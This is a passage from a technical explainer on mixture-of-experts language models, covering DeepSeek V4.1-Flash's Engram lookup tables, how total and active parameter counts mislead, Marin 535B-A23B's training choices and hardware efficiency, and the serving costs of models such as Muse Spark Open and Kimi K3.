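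A bigger table adds parameters but almost no computation, because the model still reads the same number of rows for each token. DeepSeek's September 2026 model, V4.1-Flash, has two Engram layers with 24 tables each, eight for each phrase length from two to four tokens. Each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, so the tables hold 196 billion parameters in all. For each token, the model reads 48 rows, or 12,288 numbers. By comparison, a single expert in the same model multiplies the token's vector by 35 million weights.

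Tables can also be stored in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the processor's. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can fetch the rows while the processor is still working on earlier layers. A router, by contrast, can't choose a layer's experts until it has the token's vector at that layer. In a test with a table of 100 billion parameters, fetching rows from ordinary memory slowed a dense 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8%.

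### Moving parameters from experts to tables

Cheng and colleagues tested whether table parameters help a model as much as expert parameters. They trained models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion total parameters, with about a tenth of the parameters active. At each size, they moved parameters from routed experts to tables while keeping total parameters, active parameters and training computation the same.

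As tables took a larger share of the parameters that don't run on a given token, loss fell and then rose, with its lowest point at 20% to 25%. In the larger model, that share lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, that drop is equivalent to about 18% more training computation. At 60%, loss was about the same as with experts alone, and it was higher when still more parameters were moved into tables, which can store phrases but can't work out anything new from the context.

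They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. One has 72 routed experts per layer and 26.7 billion parameters in total. Another has the same total, but with 55 routed experts per layer and a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters. A third enlarges the table to 18.5 billion parameters. All three use 3.8 billion parameters for each token.

| Test | Experts only | Fewer experts, 5.7B table | Fewer experts, 18.5B table |
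|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult mixed tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| MATH | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

At equal model size, adding a table of phrases improved results on BIG-Bench Hard more than twice as much as on TriviaQA, although such a table might be expected to help mainly with facts. The paper's explanation is that lookups save the early layers work, which leaves more layers for reasoning. Comparing the models' internal vectors supports this, since layer 5 of the model with a table most resembles about layer 12 of the model without one.

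The table does hold many of the model's facts. When the researchers switched it off in the trained model, the TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its original value, while the score on a reading comprehension test fell only to 93%. Switching the table off exaggerates its importance, because the model had never trained without it. Replacing experts with a table raised the TriviaQA score by only 1.9 points, so the table seems to hold mostly facts that the experts would otherwise have stored.

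Enlarging the table from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters increased the model's total parameter count by 48%. The loss fell by another 0.012, but the MMLU score barely changed and programming performance got worse. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger table needed more training, since its advantage in training loss was still growing when training ended.

### V4.1-Flash: a different model for reading and writing

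*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram's tables and 552 billion in its backbone, which is the rest of the model. The tables hold about 27% of the parameters that don't run on a given token, close to the best share in the small experiments. But those experiments kept total parameters at ten times the active ones, while V4.1-Flash stores 47 times as many parameters as it runs when generating text.

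V4.1-Flash also runs 16 billion parameters on each token it generates but only 8 billion on each token of a prompt. In an ordinary transformer, every layer makes keys and values from its own input, so a prompt has to go through all the layers before the model can answer. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and the upper 20 make their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can stop there. The last 128 prompt tokens continue through the upper layers because those layers also use ordinary attention over the most recent tokens. Generated tokens go through all 40 layers.

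Sharing also shrinks the cache, because only four layers create long-range entries and the others reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for each token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. With 4-bit numbers, an entry and its indexer key take 356 bytes, or 890 bytes per token. A million tokens then take 0.9 gigabytes, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs.

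DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. If every training token went through all 40 layers, pretraining took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half as many as V4-Pro's. These are some of the base models' scores:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 30.1% | 55.2% | 42.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam subjects) | 68.3% | 73.5% | 74.1% |
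| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 46.5% | 53.9% | 53.1% |
| MATH | 57.4% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| HumanEval | 69.5% | 76.8% | 79.4% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 44.7% | 51.5% | 45.2% |

V4-Pro scores higher than V4.1-Flash on 12 of the 16 text tests and leads by 13 points on facts, so the paper is too generous in calling V4.1-Flash "fully on par with its predecessors". V4.1-Flash had the lowest loss on DeepSeek's own held-out documents and code, but its training data included more recent code than V4-Pro's, which may have given it an advantage there.

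After later training, V4.1-Flash was well ahead of V4-Pro on agent tasks. It scored 74.2% against 62.7% on the programming test DeepSWE, and 31.2% against 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. V4-Pro kept small leads on GPQA Diamond and the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek (2026) credits the results to new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning. It attributes essentially all the gains from later training to better tasks and training environments, because the algorithms were standard.

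V4.1-Flash recalls more facts than V4-Flash, but how much Engram contributed is unknown. V4.1-Flash also has a backbone nearly twice as large and trained on 41% more tokens, and DeepSeek didn't publish a version of it without the Engram tables.

### What total and active counts leave out

Alibaba made a similar choice with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of the Qwen4 architecture. The model card lists 125 billion parameters, with 6 billion active, but SemiAnalysis points out that this excludes an n-gram table of 51 billion parameters. The cloud company Yotta Labs (2026) says the table covers 20 million phrases of two or three tokens and that the model reads it at an early layer. That is about 2,550 parameters per phrase.

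| Parameters (billions) | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, attention and other layers | 284 | 1,600 | 552 | 125 |
| Lookup tables | none | none | 196 | 51 |
| Active on a prompt token | 13 | 49 | 8 | 6 |
| Active on a generated token | 13 | 49 | 16 | 6 |

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion total parameters without its lookup tables and 748 billion with them. The tables add to the model's storage needs, but at one byte per parameter they can take up 196 gigabytes of ordinary server memory instead of scarce processor memory. Their effect on capability isn't equivalent to that of a fixed number of other parameters. In the small experiments, moving the first fifth of the unused parameters into tables improved the model, but moving most of them made it worse. The same 196 billion table parameters would therefore affect capability differently in a model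 with more or fewer experts.

In V4.1-Flash, the average number of active parameters per token depends on how much the model reads and writes, so whether it needs less computation than V4-Flash depends on the task. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000, the average is 8.2 billion and the whole task takes 37% less computation than with V4-Flash. If it reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100,000, the average is 15.8 billion and the task takes 22% more. These figures leave out attention's comparisons between tokens.

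These choices can change a comparison considerably. Raschka divides 16 billion active parameters by a total of 552 billion, which leaves out the tables, and gets an active share of 2.9% for V4.1-Flash, the lowest on his list. Using the prompt figure of 8 billion and including the tables gives 1.1%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says the model has a third of V4-Pro's total parameters and a quarter of its active ones. The total would be almost half of V4-Pro's if it included the tables. The quarter matches the average of 8 and 16 billion, but neither figure on its own.

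Some parameters in a released file have no effect on capability. NVIDIA (2026) lists the July version of V4-Flash at 304 billion parameters, 20 billion more than DeepSeek's figure for the April version. The extra parameters are a drafting module, a small network that predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. This makes generation faster, but the main model still determines which tokens to keep.

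## Training and serving costs: Marin 535B-A23B and Muse Spark Open

Companies pay for processor time, and some designs keep processors busier than others. Most of the savings measured in the experiments so far are in operations, and they become equal savings of time only if the hardware runs every design equally well. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, compared its recipe for a model with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters with its older dense recipe. The newer recipe was 6.7 times as efficient by operation count, but the actual speedup on Google's TPU v4 processors was 3.6 times, according to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*.

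### Choosing a size to meet a deadline

Marin began at Stanford University and is now part of the nonprofit Open Athena. Its largest model, with 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026, almost four weeks earlier than the date given in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026).

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains how the team chose the design. Marin received 768 NVIDIA GB200 processors on July 15 and wanted to train the best model it could by December. That left about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. The team considered how much each design learns per operation, how fast it generates text and, most importantly, how well it uses the processors in practice.

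Hardware efficiency is usually measured by model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the processors' peak arithmetic that goes into operations the model needs. Waiting for data doesn't count toward this share, and neither does repeating a calculation to save memory. Marin reached an MFU of 21.5%.

MFU was so important because, by a rough calculation, each percentage point let the run process about 0.8 trillion more tokens. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that the run used 11 racks, and Marin counts on 64 working processors in each. At a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per processor, these 704 processors could perform 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 80 days. An MFU of 21.5% reduces that to 2.4 × 10²⁴, enough for about 17 trillion tokens at 6 operations per active parameter per token.

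Every week before the launch, the team asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by December than starting training immediately. A week's delay would have taken up 7 of the 80 training days, so the tuning would have had to raise MFU from 21.5% to about 23.6% to compensate. A design that learned 5% more per operation but ran 10% slower would have been a bad choice because it would have learned less by December.

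### From 360 to 535 billion parameters

Memory set the first limit on total parameters. With its original method, Marin could fit at most 360 billion parameters in one rack (Wojdyla, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, 2026). Its training setup needs 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer data, or 5.8 terabytes for a model of that size. The 64 processors in a rack have about 12.7 terabytes of memory in total, but intermediate results and temporary copies also need space.

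With that method, each processor stores a slice of every layer and collects the rest of a layer's weights from the other processors when it needs them. Marin switched to expert parallelism, which keeps each expert on its own processor and sends the tokens there. Processors no longer needed temporary copies of all the experts, which made room for 535 billion parameters, with the same 23 billion active.

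Sending tokens to the experts also moves less data than sending the experts' weights to the processors. In Wojdyla's example, each processor handles 65,536 tokens at a time and sends each token to eight experts as 3,072 two-byte numbers. This adds up to about 3.2 gigabytes per layer, and the processor gets the same amount back. One layer's experts hold about 11 billion weights, or 22 gigabytes, and the original method would have sent nearly all of them to every processor. Marin's experts use LatentMoE's compressed inputs, which halve the token traffic.

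The speed of the connections between processors limits how widely a model can spread its experts. Each processor can send 900 gigabytes per second within a rack but only 50 to other racks. Sending 3.2 gigabytes therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds within a rack and 64 between racks, and the model repeats this transfer in each of 48 layers.

Marin's first version of expert parallelism reduced quality because it capped the tokens sent to each group of experts and dropped 3.4% of the assignments. With eight assignments per token, about one token in four would lose an expert in any given layer. Two shared experts still process every token, which limits the damage. Marin later switched to a version that can send a variable number of tokens to each group.

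### Evidence for Marin's experts and attention

Marin runs 8 of 384 routed experts on each token, which gives it the same sparsity factor of 48 as Kimi K2. Three of every four attention layers read only the latest 2,048 tokens, and the fourth reads the whole text. Based on the published dimensions, the cache takes a fixed 0.45 gigabytes for the layers with the 2,048-token limit and grows by about 37 kilobytes per token for the others. Without that limit, the cache would grow by 258 kilobytes per token.

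Dial's main argument for these choices is reliability. Marin had already trained the 129-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and Snowball, a model with 67 billion total and 2 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion. Both finished within 1% of the loss the team had predicted, with no loss spikes. This evidence would have been less relevant to a very different architecture, so such a design needed a larger expected benefit to be worth trying. The team also wanted a design similar to published ones so that its later reinforcement learning could build on existing results.

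The team tested some components on smaller models:

- **Balancing the experts.** Marin uses Quantile Balancing, as Kimi K3 does. It had tested the method in a model with 32 billion total and 5 billion active parameters over 326 billion tokens.
- **Limiting the output scores.** Without a penalty on large scores, the loss blew up in models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. Marin kept the penalty.
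- **Training the embeddings.** Marin's optimizer holds the size of most weight matrices constant. When the team applied this to the embedding table, the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median. Raising the learning rate for the embeddings by 20% increased that to about 60 times, and raising it by 40% to about 700 times. The team switched the embeddings to an ordinary optimizer.

These tests show which choices make training stable but give little evidence of how much each one adds to a model's abilities. Snowball is better evidence of a gain in capability. Its base model used a tenth of the training computation and a sixteenth of the active parameters of Marin's earlier dense 32-billion-parameter model, yet beat it on the tests Marin had used for the dense model's launch (Feuer, 2026, *Post-Training in the Open*). However, Snowball stores twice as many weights, and Marin had improved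 other parts of its recipe in the meantime.

### When fewer operations give a better model

Marin chose its size partly by judgment. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, an August 2026 study from Amazon, turns the same problem into a calculation called MOSAIC. It looks for the design with the lowest predicted loss that a given set of processors can train in a given time. The operations available are

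peak speed × number of processors × time × MFU

and MFU depends on the design. The loss comes from a law fitted to about 150 training runs:

L = 8.46/P^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/a^0.125 + 0.712/(a^0.557 × P^0.170 × G^0.951) + 0.313

P is total parameters, D is training tokens, a is the share of parameters that are active, and G is granularity, measured relative to a dense layer 2.5 times as wide as the model's vectors. Storing more parameters lowers the first term, and activating a smaller share of them raises the third and fourth.

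A second model predicts MFU from measured speeds of calculation and communication. For each design, it tests different ways of dividing the work among processors and excludes any that don't fit in memory. It also counts the time processors sit idle. If eight groups of processors each hold some of the layers and pass batches along like an assembly line, some groups are idle while the line fills and empties. This idle time equals 88% of the working time with 8 batches in each training step, and 22% with 32 batches. The model's MFU predictions were off by 9% to 13% on average.

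If only the number of operations matters, the best design under the law is the sparsest one within the range of the data, with 1.5% of parameters active. In an example with 32 processors and five days, that design runs too slowly to finish its planned training. The best design for that hardware activates a larger share of its parameters, and its predicted loss is 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design trained for the same five days.

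The study's main example assumes 256 processors running for 20 days. For this budget, MOSAIC selects a model with about 330 billion total and 14.5 billion active parameters that runs 2 of its 96 experts. Its predicted MFU is only 12.4%, and training takes 1.23 × 10²³ operations. Another candidate, with fewer, larger experts, would perform 1.94 × 10²³ operations in the same time but end with a higher loss. The best design for these processors is therefore neither the one that reduces loss most per operation nor the one that performs the most operations.

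The best share of active parameters stayed between about 3.7% and 8.5% across budgets of 10 to 40 days and 128 to 1,024 processors. DeepSeek-V3 (5.5%), Marin (4.3%) and Kimi K3 (3.7%) are in or at the edge of that range. This may be partly a coincidence, since their developers used different hardware and software and had to consider the cost of serving.

The law also gives an estimate of what Marin gained by switching to expert parallelism. If granularity stays the same, going from 360 to 535 billion total parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.007, as much as training on about a quarter more text. By this estimate, the switch would have been worthwhile even if it had slowed training by almost a fifth. The estimate is rough because it applies the law far outside the range of its data.

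Amazon's team tested four designs in real training runs:

| Total / active parameters (billions) | Experts run and stored | Granularity | Predicted MFU | Predicted, relative to the fastest | Measured, relative to the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 / 8.5 | 2 of 128 | 4 | 14.0% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 126 / 5.6 | 2 of 128 | 8 | 11.6% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 66 / 8.5 | 2 of 32 | 4 | 21.8% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
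| 66 / 7.3 | 2 of 32 | 2 | 23.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The measured order matches the prediction. For most of the training, the 126-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 250-billion one after the same number of operations. When the two are compared by hardware time, the larger model moved ahead much earlier. The two curves are very close by the end, so the result supports the method modestly.

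The measured differences in speed are smaller than predicted. The 250-billion-parameter model ran at 84% of the fastest model's MFU rather than the predicted 60%. If MOSAIC overestimates how much sparse designs slow training, the best design is probably somewhat sparser than the one it selects.

### Muse Spark Open for one user

MOSAIC covers only training, but a popular model may spend far more processor time answering users. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released on October 15, 2026, has 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters. At 16 bits per weight it takes 1,632 gigabytes of memory, and at 4 bits 408. (The 4-bit format that Meta uses also stores a scaling factor for every 16 weights, which adds up to an eighth.)

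Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Each has up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so together they can hold the model at 4 or 8 bits but not at 16.

The speed of text generation for one user depends mostly on how fast a computer can read weights from memory. For each token, it reads the 42 billion active weights, which take up 21 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A Mac Studio reads 1.2 terabytes per second, so two machines that each run half of the layers in turn can generate at most 57 tokens per second. A dense model with 816 billion parameters would have to read all 408 gigabytes for each token and couldn't exceed 3 tokens per second. Real speeds would be lower because these estimates leave out the KV cache and communication between the machines.

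For a single user, then, extra experts are almost free as long as there is memory to hold them.

### Many users read many more experts

A server generates tokens for many users at once. With a dense model, it reads the weights once for the whole batch, but with a mixture-of-experts model it has to read every expert that the router selects for at least one token.

The expected number of experts it reads in a layer is easy to derive if every expert is equally likely to be chosen and tokens choose independently. With k of E experts running on each token:

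1. A token chooses a particular expert with probability k/E and misses it with probability 1 − k/E.
2. All B tokens in the batch miss that expert with probability (1 − k/E)^B.
3. At least one token chooses it with probability 1 − (1 − k/E)^B.
4. Adding this probability over all E experts gives the expected number of distinct experts, E(1 − (1 − k/E)^B).

Kimi K3 runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so a batch of 64 tokens uses on average 896 × (1 − (55/56)⁶⁴), or about 613, different experts. The tokens make 1,024 choices in total, but many of them overlap.

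Muse Spark Open runs 8 of 256 experts, according to a summary labeled as AI-generated on NVIDIA's (2026) page. With the model's parameter counts, this is enough to work out how much a server has to read. The 774 billion inactive weights belong to the 248 experts that don't run on a given token, so one expert from every layer totals 3.1 billion weights. The remaining 17 billion run on every token.

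| Tokens in the batch | Distinct experts per layer, Kimi K3 | Distinct experts per layer, Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark weights read per step, 4-bit | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 21 GB | 21 GB |
| 8 | 120 | 57 | 98 GB | 12 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 222 | 356 GB | 5.6 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 256 | 408 GB | 1.6 GB |

Increasing the batch from 1 to 64 tokens cuts the weights read per token by a factor of 3.8, compared with 64 in a dense model. Beyond 64 tokens, almost every expert is in use, so further tokens add little to the total weights read.

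Real batches should need somewhat fewer experts than the formula gives. Tokens share experts more often if the router selects some experts more than others, or if it sends tokens from similar texts to the same ones.

The formula also shows that total parameters affect speed as well as memory at medium batch sizes. Suppose Muse Spark Open had 128 experts per layer instead of 256 and still ran eight per token. For one user, the server would read the same 21 gigabytes per token. For a batch of 64, it would read 205 gigabytes per step instead of 356, which is 42% less.

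The same effect reduces the benefit of speculative decoding, which uses a drafting module like the one in V4-Flash. Inference blog's *The economics of speculative decoding* (2026) notes that in a small batch, each drafted token tends to need new experts. Checking four tokens at once with Muse Spark Open would use about 30 experts per layer and read 2.7 times as many weights as generating one. Even if all four drafts were right, the speedup from reading weights less often would be about 1.5 times, compared with 4 times for a dense model.

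### Desktop, server and cluster

Batching helps less at longer contexts because each user has a separate KV cache. A larger batch lets more tokens share each read of the weights, but it doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per token.

The table applies this to a model with Muse Spark Open's parameter counts and DeepSeek-V3's cache of 70 kilobytes per token. The batch sizes are examples.

| | Two Mac Studios | One server with eight B200s | Rack of 72 GB300s |
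|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 TB | 1.4 TB | about 20 TB |
| Tokens generated together | 1 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Weights read per token, 4-bit | 21 GB | 5.6 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Context at which the cache takes as much reading as the weights | 300,000 tokens | 79,000 tokens | 2,800 tokens |
| Main costs | Memory to hold the model, reading active weights | Memory for weights and caches, reading most experts | Reading caches, computation, traffic between processors |
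| Cheapest design | Few active parameters, with total parameters up to the memory limit | Fewer total parameters and a small cache | Many experts, few active parameters, a small cache and compressed expert inputs |
| Published speed | None from Meta (calculated limit of 57 tokens per second) | For GLM-5.1, all targets met with 90 users | For Muse Spark Open, up to 50,000 tokens per second per processor |

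On a desktop with one user and a short context, the number of active parameters matters most for speed. A 100,000-token context would lower the speed limit from 57 to about 43 tokens per second. Better attention would therefore help, but not as much as halving the active parameters would.

The closest measured example of serving on a single server is GLM-5.1, which has 754 billion total parameters. Yoneda (2026), in *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node*, reports that tuning cut the 90th-percentile time to first token on eight H200 processors from 59 seconds to 3.8 seconds. The model stayed the same size, so the whole improvement came from software and settings. Eight newer B200s met every target with 90 users.

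Kimi K3's larger total parameter count makes it too big for a server like the one in the table, however few experts run on each token. Its weights take about 1.6 terabytes even with 4-bit experts. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors, according to Kimi.

On a large cluster, the weights are spread over many processors and each step handles thousands of tokens, so storing more experts adds little to the cost of serving each token. Attention affects that cost far more. With 2,048 users at 100,000 tokens each, DeepSeek-V3's attention caches would take 14 terabytes, and reading them would take 35 times as long as reading the weights. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's caches, at 0.9 kilobytes per token, would take 0.2 terabytes for the same users.

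The AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page also gives a maximum of 600 tokens per second for each user. The two maximums probably come from different settings, because larger batches raise a processor's total output but slow down the output for each user. The figure of 50,000 tokens per second probably also includes prompt tokens. These take much less processor time than generated tokens because the model reads many of them at once, and a server can reuse the cache when part of a prompt repeats. Moonshot's prices for K3 follow the same pattern, at $15 per million generated tokens, $3 per million prompt tokens and $0.30 per million cached prompt tokens.

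The choice of processor can affect cost as much as the model's design, and the cheapest hardware for one mixture-of-experts model is not always the cheapest for another. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) compares processors by tokens per dollar on long agent tasks. For Kimi K3, Google's TPUv7 delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as four alternatives from NVIDIA and AMD, and was competitive with NVIDIA's GB300 racks. For Muse Spark Open, which Meta designed with NVIDIA-style processors in mind, the TPU was competitive but did not have a similar lead.
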